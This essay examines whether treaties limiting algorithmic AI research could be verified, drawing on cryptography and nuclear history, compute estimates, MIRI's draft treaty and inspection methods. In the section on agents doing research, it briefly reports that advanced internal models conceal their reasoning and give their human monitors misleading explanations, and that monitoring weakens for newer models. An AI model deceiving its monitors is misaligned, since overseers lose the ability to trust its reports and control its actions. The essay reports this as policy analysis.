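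The Soviet scientists may also have had help from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Hirsch and Mathews considered his information on the hydrogen bomb worse than useless. But *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction* (Goncharov, 1997) shows that a 1946 design by Fuchs and John von Neumann already used radiation to compress fusion fuel.

The best evidence that fallout revealed the idea comes from Bethe, who said British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got it from debris the Americans had shared with them from the Soviet test of November 1955. This recollection is second-hand. Bethe also thought the British had taken about three years to build their bomb after studying the debris, but their first successful fusion test came only 18 months after the Soviet one.

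### Hidden until somebody uses it

The cases differ most in what the people who knew the secret had done with it.

| Secret | Who knew | How long it held | Trace | Who read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | Three inventors, plus colleagues at GCHQ and the NSA | 6 years until outsiders had the idea, almost 28 until GCHQ's announcement | Remarks by insiders | Diffie by 1982, without confirmation |
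| Differential cryptanalysis | Ten named developers, several consultants and NSA staff | About 16 years | The S-boxes | The Stanford group in part, others only after 1990 |
| Wartime fission research | Many physicists and some journal editors | A year or two | Missing papers | Flerov, at the time |
| Hydrogen bomb design | A national weapons programme | Less than 5 years until a Soviet equivalent, almost 30 for the public | Fallout | Probably British scientists, and De Geer with hindsight |

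GCHQ's discovery comes closest to an idea without any signature, because the agency left it on paper. IBM's knowledge became visible when the company used it to design a cipher, and the Teller–Ulam design became visible when the United States exploded a device based on it. An idea may therefore stay hidden until somebody builds, tests or uses it. Even then, outsiders may not understand what they see. The S-boxes were public for well over a decade before any outsider could fully explain them, and Swedish analysts had radioactive samples but did not know what to look for without the idea behind the design. Flerov is the exception, since he detected a weapons project years before there was a weapon, but he did so from people's behaviour and learned only that the project existed.

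### Secrets that nobody has revealed

Historians can study only the secrets that came out. Ellis writes that intelligence agencies normally reveal such work only after showing that "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". An agency has good reason to keep a method secret while outsiders haven't found it, so the most successful secrets are missing from the table. Inman's claim may describe one of them, or it may be a garbled version of the British work. In 1999 Campbell reported that nobody had verified it.

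As a hypothetical example, suppose agencies made 100 secret discoveries in the same year, 50 easy and 50 hard. Outsiders have a 20% chance each year of finding each easy one and a 1% chance of finding each hard one. If agencies admit to a discovery only after outsiders have also made it, a historian looking back after 20 years will know of about 49 easy discoveries and 9 hard ones. The historian might conclude that outsiders usually catch up within a few years, unaware that about 41 hard discoveries are still secret.

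The sample is also skewed in the other direction, because a discovery that outsiders notice within weeks hardly counts as secret, and nobody writes its history. The four cases therefore show that some ideas have stayed hidden for many years, but not how often that happens.

They are also a poor guide to AI laboratories. GCHQ's discovery involved only three inventors and some colleagues who read their reports, whereas AI laboratories employ thousands of people. Few of those employees know every method, but each additional person who knows one makes a leak more likely.

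An AI laboratory also usually has to run experiments to find out whether a method helps, whereas Ellis needed a few minutes and no equipment. GCHQ could leave its discovery unused for years, but a company that has paid for an algorithmic insight will want to put it into a model and sell access. Using an insight in a product needn't end its secrecy, though. IBM used its knowledge of the attack to design a cipher that anyone could examine, and still kept the attack secret for about 16 years.

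## The indirect traces of software progress

A laboratory looking for a better training method has to run experiments, pay people and keep records. If it finds a method and uses it, its models may become better, cheaper or faster, and it may publish some of their output. Outsiders can observe some of this and try to work out what happened inside the laboratory.

Research leaves traces before any new model exists, but outsiders usually need access or luck to see them. Using the results leaves traces later, and anyone with an account can measure many of these. Each trace can also have causes other than the research an agreement might forbid.

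| Trace | What it can show | Innocent cause of the same sign | When outsiders can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Somebody is testing methods | Any other computing job of that size | During the work, with access to the chips |
| People | The fields a laboratory is investing in | Ordinary growth, better pay elsewhere | Often at once, before there are results |
| Spending | The size of the research effort | More expensive chips, larger models | Months after the company spends the money |
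| Internal records | What the researchers tried | Permitted work that uses similar code | When the company opens them or somebody leaks them |
| Performance | Something about the model improved | More compute, training aimed at the tests | After release |
| Price | The model may be cheaper to run | Competition, cheaper chips | After release |
| Speed | Some features of the design | Faster chips, better serving software | After release |
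| Published results | An ability that no public model has | More compute, expert human help | When somebody chooses to publish |

### Experiments on sixteen chips

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 methods that Meta used to train Llama 3 or DeepSeek used to train V3, including methods they had kept from earlier versions. For each method, he added up the estimated compute for every model trained for the paper that introduced it. Where he could, he also recorded how fast the chips were. The transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips.

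According to Barnett's figures, 24 of the 36 methods took less than 10²² FLOP. Nine of these took almost none, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and could be tested without training a whole model. He found hardware figures for 23 methods, 15 of which needed no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. But a method can need many chips and still use little compute. One way of splitting a large model among chips took the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s, though only for short tests.

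An experiment of 10²² FLOP is therefore larger than most of those in the sample. If 16 H100s run at 40% of their peak speed, it takes

10²² / (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 million seconds

or about 18 days. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, they draw about 21 kilowatts. The largest data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, and one that draws 300 uses about 14,000 times as much power as the experiment. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating a site's computing from its electricity use, but warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. An 18-day experiment on two servers is far below that level.

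Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, because researchers seldom publish them. If a laboratory ran nine failures of the same size for every success, the total would be 10²³ FLOP, and the 16 chips would be busy for six months. The hardware figures probably also understate the work, because Barnett had no hardware figure for ten of the twelve methods that took more than 10²² FLOP.

Experiments are also getting bigger. Among the methods that took more than negligible compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Seven of the eight methods from 2024 in the sample took more than 10²² FLOP. If the trend continues, a typical new method in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, which would be much easier for inspectors to notice. But Barnett measured what researchers used when they had plenty of chips, and they could probably manage with less. He also covered only open models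 and only pretraining, the long first stage of training. His conclusion that limits on chips won't be enough supports the position of MIRI, which wants limits on research as well, but he published the whole table, so anyone can check the counts.

A method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model, as the shrinking advantage of Muon showed. MIRI points out that many methods need a test at scale, which Barnett's totals often leave out. A test run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy the 16 chips for five years. To finish it in 18 days, a laboratory would need about 1,600 chips and two megawatts of power. Inspectors are therefore more likely to notice a laboratory testing an idea on a large model than somebody first finding it.

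Experiments at a leading laboratory use a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. If such a company promised to stop its research but kept using as many chips, it would have to explain how it was using them, though it might have a good explanation, such as having more customers.

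### How many researchers matter

Few people can design experiments for the most advanced models. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and thinks that probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

MIRI also guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, progress in algorithms would fall to perhaps 33% of its present rate. It calls these "uncertain gut estimates", and no survey or experiment supports them. The guess also depends on how well the next 500 researchers could replace the first 500. Even if the guess is right, and algorithms now improve threefold a year, a third of that pace (on a log scale) would still be a gain of about 44% a year.

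Watching a few hundred people is much easier than watching millions, and outsiders already do some of it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and The Information reported it on the day OpenAI told its staff. Such news arrives before any result, perhaps by a year or more. But outsiders can learn little about the research from it, because a company may hire a specialist to work on a new idea, to replace somebody, or to keep a competitor from hiring them.

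People inside a laboratory can reveal much more. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards and legal protection for employees who report violations, and regular interviews so that staff don't have to come forward on their own. They cite a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of its customers' money, a case the bank settled for $415 million in 2016.

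Employees of AI companies already talk to journalists. In November 2026 Axios drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They described unreleased models far more capable than the public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. They discussed what the models could do and how hard they were to control, but the coverage doesn't explain which training methods produced them. Some of the employees wanted training to stop, which gave them a reason to stress the danger. Inc. Russia notes that outsiders can't check the claims while the companies keep the models' characteristics secret.

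### What accounts and records reveal

Company accounts show how much money goes into research, but not what the research produces. Anthropic had to publish its finances when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, less than a third of it on serving customers. At least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier.

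Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides their cost among training, research and serving. Almost any single experiment could therefore go unnoticed in the $5.9 billion. An experiment of 10²² FLOP costs about $21,000, so that sum would pay for 280,000 of them. A company that only trained a larger model with old methods would show the same rise in spending.

Code, experiment logs and internal messages come closest to the idea itself, because they show what the researchers tried. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could interview staff, audit documents and training transcripts, and possibly review code. An inspector who doesn't know the purpose of the work can still misread these records. An experiment meant to make safety research on a model cheaper may use the same code as one meant to make training cheaper.

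Companies occasionally publish a small part of their internal records. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal measurements of pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They show each model's log-perplexity, which is its average loss per token, on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the models hadn't seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.1 for the recent model. OpenAI reports that the recent model began to solve open problems in mathematics, even though the difference in scores looks small.

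Outsiders learned some of this years late. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a graph OpenAI shared shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. So OpenAI's gains in that period must have come almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for one larger model, GPT-4.5. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

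The measurements have weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists himself. They miss everything that happens after pretraining, and other developers' scores wouldn't be comparable because they use different data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out. The figures also don't separate software from compute, and OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and compute investments together. No other laboratory has published such figures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, since companies normally treat them as trade secrets.

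### Better, cheaper and faster models

Without such records, outsiders have to study the models that companies release. Test scores can show clearly that something has changed. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But part of that gain comes from the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer.

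Scores are much harder to attribute to a cause when nobody announces one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a dispute from 2025. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than its predecessor, by Epoch AI's estimate. Headlines announced that larger training runs no longer produced worthwhile gains. Others thought OpenAI was short of chips, since a run that continued the old trend would have needed at least 200,000 of its roughly 500,000, and it also needed chips for customers and experiments. They added that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Different observers therefore took the same released model as evidence of stalled progress or of better software. OpenAI's own measurements, published more than a year later, gave some support to both sides, since they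 showed that pretraining had hardly improved by GPT-5.2 but improved after that.

A lower price can mean that a developer has found a way to run its models with less compute. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) relays a comparison by Epoch AI on university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 27% of them while producing 43 million tokens. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million. Customers pay by the token, so they would notice this difference at once. But the drop in tokens doesn't prove an equal saving in compute, because GPT-5.2 may need more compute for each token.

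Prices also depend on what customers will pay. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency, but it didn't give the share of each. The accounts that Tom's Hardware analysed show that Anthropic spent 88 cents of every dollar it earned on serving customers in the first half of 2025, and only about 15 cents a year later. Better software may explain a good part of that fall, but so may cheaper chips, fuller use of them, or customers who paid more for the same amount of computing.

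The price of using AI models can rise while the software gets better. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that a chip shortage will make access to the best models more expensive, even as developers find more efficient ways to train and run them. An outsider who treated price as a direct measure of efficiency would wrongly conclude that the software had become worse.

Response times can reveal something about a model's design. In September 2026 Epoch AI sent prompts of different lengths to two versions of GPT-5.6 and two of Claude 5 and measured how long each took to begin its answer. In full attention, the model compares every token with every other, so a prompt ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. GPT-5.6's delay grew in roughly this way, while Claude's grew almost in proportion to prompt length. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic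 had chosen very different architectures, and it reached the same result under three sets of assumptions about measurement noise.

Epoch AI's test is one of the best examples of an outsider learning about a secret design from a product, but it shows only that full attention probably plays a smaller part in Claude. It doesn't show what Anthropic uses instead or how much training compute the design saves, and Epoch AI could run it only after both models were on sale.

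Overall speed is harder to interpret than the shape of the curve. OpenAI says its engineers continually measure the system that serves GPT-5.6, look for the largest gaps and make changes that reduce delays and costs. This is software progress in the broad sense, because it gets more out of the same chips, but an agreement that restricted only research on training would allow it. A customer who got faster answers also couldn't tell whether the company had changed the model, the serving software or the chips.

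### Proofs from models nobody could use

All of these measurements can be made only after a release, and by 2026 the best models often existed inside a company for some time before outsiders could use them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by what it called an internal frontier model. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, notes that the company released roughly half of the results without confirming them. Outsiders learned from the manuscripts that OpenAI had a model with unusual mathematical ability, but only after the model had done the work.

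Six weeks later, a similar case gave a minimum for the delay. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on his website that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* says he and Claude worked on the proof for six weeks, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* says he used an unreleased version of Claude. If both accounts are right, Anthropic had the model, or an earlier version of it, at least six weeks before the public heard what it could do, and must have trained it earlier still.

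Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the check on his own computer and knew of at least three others who had done the same. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct. Mathematicians still have to examine it, and it is more than 250,000 pages long. But outsiders can check it without trusting Anthropic, which makes it better evidence of ability than a score the company measured itself.

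The proof is still poor evidence of software progress. A better training method, a much larger training run or heavy use of computing during those six weeks could have made it possible. So could Alpöge's own skill, although he wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. The timing of the announcement also depended on him. He asked Anthropic's chief executive about going public a few days beforehand and wrote that he couldn't have lived with waiting longer. A more patient mathematician might have delayed it for months. Companies are also less likely to advertise an ability that looks dangerous than one that wins admiration.

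### Less to read in the journals

For most of the past decade, outsiders learned about new methods by reading papers. In 2020 OpenAI described the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in detail, and in 2022 Google published detailed measurements of how compute, data and architecture affect a model's abilities. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan et al.) uses these examples to argue that companies should return to this older norm. By February 2024 top AI companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing altogether, according to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024).

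More recent data show the same trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training duration for several of their largest models. Outsiders can still estimate the training compute. A December 2025 index of AI developers' openness found the whole industry opaque about training data and training compute (Stanford University, 2025).

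Companies still publish papers, but the subjects have changed. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from a set of 9,439 generative AI papers that leading companies and universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' safety and reliability papers increasingly concerned alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and testing. These papers are useful, but they seldom explain how to train a stronger model with the same compute.

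A July 2026 study, described in a news report that Roughly Daily reproduces, looked at private AI companies worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, and together they accounted for about one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025. The figure covers many firms that build products on other companies' models and have few methods of their own to report, so it is better evidence about the industry than about the leading laboratories.

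Even a released model may contain a technique that outsiders know only from rumour. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to an opinion column, Mint's *Caution*, the model reportedly uses a method called recurrent depth to reason without writing out all its steps in words. A few years earlier, the company might have described such a method in a paper.

Silence is a weaker sign now than it was for Flerov in 1942. Most laboratories routinely keep quiet about their best methods, so an observer can infer little from one more silent laboratory.

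### Three weak signs and one cause

Any single trace is thus weak evidence, but several together may be strong. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain laboratory is doing forbidden research. The odds are 1 to 19. It then sees a sign that is three times as likely if the laboratory is breaking the rules as it is if the laboratory is innocent. The new odds are

old odds × 3 = 3 to 19

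which is a probability of about 14%. If it sees three such signs and they are independent, it multiplies by three each time:

1/19 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/19

The probability is now about 59%. Three signs that are each unconvincing have turned an unlikely suspicion into a probable one.

Independence here means that among innocent laboratories, one sign doesn't make the others more likely. Commercial secrecy breaks this condition. A company preparing an important product may stop publishing, recruit specialists and spend more on compute for ordinary business reasons. An observer who treats these as three independent signs overstates the evidence, because they partly share a cause.

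The effect can be large. Suppose five of 100 laboratories are breaking the rules, and each rule-breaker has a 90% chance of showing each sign. Of the 95 innocent laboratories, a quarter are in the middle of a secretive product launch and also have a 90% chance of showing each sign, while the rest have a 10% chance. The average chance for an innocent laboratory is then 30%, so each sign is still three times as likely at a rule-breaker.

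But the launches produce all three signs together. About 17 innocent laboratories and about four rule-breakers will show all three. The probability that a laboratory with all three signs is breaking the rules is therefore only about 17%, hardly more than the 14% from a single sign. An observer who wrongly treated the signs as independent would put it at 59%.

Silence alone is even weaker evidence that a laboratory is breaking the rules. If every rule-breaker keeps its methods secret but so do nine in ten innocent laboratories, silence raises the probability of rule-breaking only from 5% to about 5.5%.

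Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods will cover one another's weaknesses, but commercial secrecy gives some of them the same weakness. A useful extra sign has to come from something that a product launch doesn't affect. An employee's first-hand account might qualify, or an unexplained difference between a site's declared work and its electricity use. If the government in the example found such a sign in addition to the first three, and it was also three times as likely under a violation, the probability of a violation would rise from 17% to about 39%. Even that would justify an inspection much more than an accusation.

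### When agents do the research

AI systems have begun to do part of the research, which makes some of these traces weaker and others stronger. OpenAI (2026) reports that before June 2026 its coding agents worked fewer hours than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day at API prices, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000. Epoch AI estimates that this spending has recently doubled about every month.

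The number of key researchers becomes a worse guide to software progress as AI systems do more of the research. A laboratory could do much more research without hiring anyone, so outsiders would learn less from job postings and conference lists. Fewer people would need to know what the laboratory was doing, so fewer might report a violation. MIRI accepts that verification would probably be harder once AI systems do the research, which is one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon. Bello cites a September 2026 paper by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, who warn that companies could automate AI research "without external visibility".

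Agents need compute even when the experiment is small. If 100 researchers each used $600 worth of agent output a day, the total would pay for about 830 H100s running day and night at $3 an hour each. The true number would be lower because API prices include a profit, but it could still be many times the 16 chips that were enough for most of the experiments in Barnett's sample. But the agents can run in the same data centres as the models that serve customers, where their electricity use looks like any other.

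Records of that use may show when a company's staff receive a new model. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed in OpenAI's published figures that the median researcher's spending had stayed near $150 a day for weeks, then climbed steeply from late July to about $600. His best guess was that OpenAI's staff had received the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the model's arrival was visible in the company's usage records more than a month before its release. But a new tool or a larger budget could also have caused the jump, and outsiders saw the figures only after the release had begun.

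Logs can contain far more than totals. A company can store every instruction an agent receives, every program it writes and every experiment it starts, whereas human researchers discuss ideas over lunch and leave no record. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has introduced a system called Control Room that monitors the computing jobs models run inside the company and stops any that look dangerous. An inspector with access to such a system could also use it to look for research.

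The Rundown AI reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, with large differences between kinds of work. The logs may also become harder to understand. According to Yeni Şafak, Axios reported that the most advanced internal models increasingly conceal their reasoning and give their human monitors misleading explanations. OpenAI said it was less able to monitor Astra than the previous model, according to Mint. An inspector could still read the programs an agent had run and their results, but might have to infer what the agent had been trying to improve.

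## Whether limits on algorithmic research can be verified

A treaty could ban research on better training methods in a single sentence, but the governments that signed it would then have to find out whether the others had stopped. The argument that they couldn't do this from a distance has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A limit is verifiable only if breaking it produces evidence that keeping it would not.
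2. Nuclear inspectors get such evidence from matter, emissions and specialised plants.
3. Algorithmic research has none of these.
4. The indirect traces of such research are ambiguous or late.
5. Governments therefore can't verify limits on research from a distance, and need access to people, records or chips.

Even without physical signatures, inspectors with enough access might learn what they need to verify limits on algorithmic research. The common claim that nobody can verify anything about algorithms may therefore be too strong.

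### Objections to the premises

Harack and colleagues call an agreement verifiable in theory if keeping or breaking it produces evidence that the other side could obtain. Rules about where certain objects are meet this definition, but promises about intentions do not. If a researcher works out a new optimiser in her head and tells nobody, an observer could not tell that she had broken a ban on algorithmic research.

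But a government can also produce evidence that it is complying with a rule. It might close a laboratory, publish its notes and let foreign companies hire the staff. These steps are evidence because a government that intends to comply is more likely to take them. The evidence is weaker if a government that intends to cheat would lose little by taking similar steps. For example, it could close a laboratory of 300 people and move the best 20 to an unmarked office.

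*Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control"), an essay on AI weapons in the German political magazine IPG-Journal, criticizes the comparison with nuclear inspection, arguing that physical objects are not necessarily easier to verify. Many people had doubted that New START, the American-Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, could be verified credibly. Neither side opened its whole arsenal, and other nuclear states allow no such inspections at all. The essay concludes that political will is the main thing missing for AI.

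Verifying limits on algorithmic research would require political will, but even willing governments would have nothing like warheads for inspectors to count. Once Washington and Moscow had agreed to nuclear inspections, their inspectors could go to a base and count the warheads on a missile. IPG-Journal suggests that countries submit only their riskiest models and datasets for testing. That could work for models a country has declared, but it wouldn't reveal an undeclared research team.

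NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, objects to the nuclear comparison. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, so applying arms control's method of counting and capping weapons to it is a category error. In its view, states are competing over inputs such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. Nuclear safeguards also involve counting an input, though, and inspectors could do the same with chips and factories. Talent is much harder to count, and NIPP doesn't list algorithms among the inputs.

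Algorithmic research does leave some physical signature, because researchers test their ideas on chips, and a test on a very large model would be hard to hide. But most of the methods in Barnett's sample needed no more than a small cluster. Scher and colleagues, a MIRI team that includes Barnett, expect a determined intelligence service to notice large secret projects. They concede that a smaller project, such as work on an alternative to today's neural networks, might need only a few people and ordinary hardware.

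Several weak traces of hidden research add up to reliable evidence only if they are independent. They might not be, because a government that hides research from its rivals would probably use the same security service to coach the staff and clean up the records.

Piecing together traces of a violation also takes time, and a government may not be able to use the evidence it gathers. If the evidence came from a spy, publishing it could expose the spy. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. It can leave a government certain that a rival is cheating but unable to convince anyone else.

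### What MIRI's treaty would ban

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 shows what verification with access might look like. It would restrict research as well as large training runs, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They see three dangers in leaving research unrestricted. Ordinary progress would erode the limits on training compute. A sudden advance could erode them with little warning, as the transformer might have done. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress. Finally, a different approach to AI might need so few chips that limits on chips would hardly affect it.

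The treaty defines four kinds of restricted research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- ways to train models on scattered chips or otherwise evade the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would sort algorithmic research into banned work and controlled work, and the controlled work could continue under monitoring. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general AI abilities.

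The definition depends on what a piece of research will lead to, which nobody may know at the time. The transformer's inventors, for example, tested it mainly on translation, which looks like a particular application. By Barnett's estimate, they used 1/250 of the compute at which the treaty would start monitoring training runs, and their eight-chip machine would have been too small to count as a monitored cluster. An official applying the treaty in 2017 could easily have allowed this research, even though the treaty is meant to stop discoveries of this kind.

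MIRI's staff have since admitted that they don't have a good working definition of restricted research and haven't settled on a general way to verify the ban. The international body could revise the categories as the field changed, but governments could dispute each revision. Panda and McKeon conclude from nuclear treaties that definitions are annoying and critical.

### A list of approved methods

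The most promising check in the draft treaty uses a list of approved training methods. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, and inspectors would verify that the runs used only listed methods. If they found a new method, that would be evidence of forbidden research.

This would solve much of the problem of ambiguous traces, because inspectors could read the training code and check whether the method was on the list, instead of guessing from a model's performance. A secret team might still discover a better optimiser, but using it in a large run on monitored chips would carry a serious risk of being caught.

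A team could still do a good deal of research below the limit. The treaty would allow anyone to keep up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that, under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A team could therefore run about 50 experiments just below the monitoring level in a year. It would then have to test its findings at scale on hidden chips or keep them until the treaty lapsed.

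The list would also have to say what counts as a method. Wen and colleagues doubled the speed of a widely copied training recipe by changing one setting. If the list doesn't restrict settings, developers can make large gains using only approved methods, but if it does, inspectors will have to approve every learning rate. Data raises the same problem, because a company could use an approved optimiser and architecture and still make progress by choosing better web pages to train on.

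The treaty would also create a difficulty on the day it took effect, because leading companies already use methods they haven't published. To keep using these methods in medium-sized runs, companies would have to add them to the list, which would reveal them at least to the inspectors. A company that refused would have to retrain with publicly known methods.

### Watching the researchers

Inspectors who read training code can't find research that never runs on a monitored chip, so the treaty also relies on interviews, tracking and auditors. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government in the room. They would also track where those researchers worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories.

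Scher and colleagues point to precedents for most of this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. An international centre set up in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, partly so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. Neither precedent is very close, because a resident inspector watches a reactor that can't move to another building, and the scientists' salaries gave them an obvious reason to take part.

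Harack and colleagues are much more doubtful in their July 2025 Oxford report. They write that governing algorithms would require controls on personnel, and that monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible. States have ways to control people with secret knowledge. The Manhattan Project, for example, restricted where its scientists could travel and whom they could meet. But a government can't easily prove to a rival that it has applied such controls to everyone.

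A whistleblower scheme shows the difficulty. In one version that Harack and colleagues discuss, a designated group of staff would regularly travel to a neutral site, where each could report a violation in private. To protect other secrets, each might send only a single bit of information, a yes or a no. If k members of the group know about a violation and each has an independent chance w of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

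1 − (1 − w)^k

If 20 people know about a project and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. But if the government hides the project from everyone who might report it, the chance is zero. The government could also choose loyal staff or threaten their families. Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblowing can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret state projects.

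The two teams disagree more about how many people matter than about the methods. Aaron Scher is an author of both reports, and the Oxford report warns that its authors don't all agree with every claim. MIRI is more hopeful because it thinks only hundreds of people are critical to frontier research. If that group is fairly fixed, officials can ask where each member is and what they are doing. The Oxford report assumes an opponent that will cheat whenever it can get away with it. Such a government could train new people unknown to foreign officials.

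MIRI also expects a ban to work partly without verification. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a country that stopped funding and publishing forbidden research would slow it down a lot. This is plausible for companies and universities, but less reassuring for a government that has decided to cheat, because that government would fund the research and decide whether to enforce the law.

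### Showing an algorithm to an inspector

A government willing to let inspectors in faces a trade-off that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe in *Why Arms Control Is so Rare*. The other side needs enough access to judge whether the government is complying, but may use the same access to find weaknesses to exploit later. An agreement is possible only if the least access one side needs is no more than the most the other can tolerate.

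According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much unrelated information inspectors pick up, and how much the other side can already see for itself. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would learn how his security services worked. Inspecting an AI data centre would raise a milder version of this problem, because an inspector walking past the racks sees the layout of the building, the machines and the cables, which is roughly what they came to check.

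An inspector who checks an algorithm has to learn what the developer wants to protect. This is Arrow's disclosure paradox with a rival government in place of the buyer. An inspector who understood an optimiser well enough to decide whether it was new might be able to pass it on in a phone call. A dishonest government could demand inspections in order to collect methods.

Cryptographic commitments offer a partial answer. The developer runs a file through a one-way function, which turns it into a short string of characters, then gives the inspector the string and keeps the file. If the inspector later sees the file, he can run the same function and compare the results, which would reveal any change the developer had made. Because an algorithm may be only a line long, the developer should add a long random number to the file before running the function. Otherwise, the inspector could guess likely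 algorithms and test whether any of them produced the string.

A developer could commit to thousands of files and let inspectors open a random few. Harack and colleagues point out that this allows inspectors to check a large body of data while seeing only a small part of it. Suppose a laboratory commits to the logs of 1,000 experiments, 20 of which were forbidden, and inspectors open 100 at random. They would have about an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the 20.

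The laboratory's legitimate secrets face the same risk of exposure. If a permitted but valuable method appears in 20 logs, the inspectors also have an 88% chance of seeing it. Opening fewer logs would reduce this chance and the chance of detecting a violation equally.

The Oxford report's more ambitious idea is a data centre that both sides have inspected and neither controls alone. A program there could examine a developer's files and release only the result, such as "compliant" or "not compliant", so nobody on the other side would read the code. This suits questions that a program can settle, such as whether a given training script and dataset produce a given set of weights. But whether a method would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence is a matter of judgement. An AI system might be able to make that judgement inside the data centre, but both governments would first have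 to trust it.

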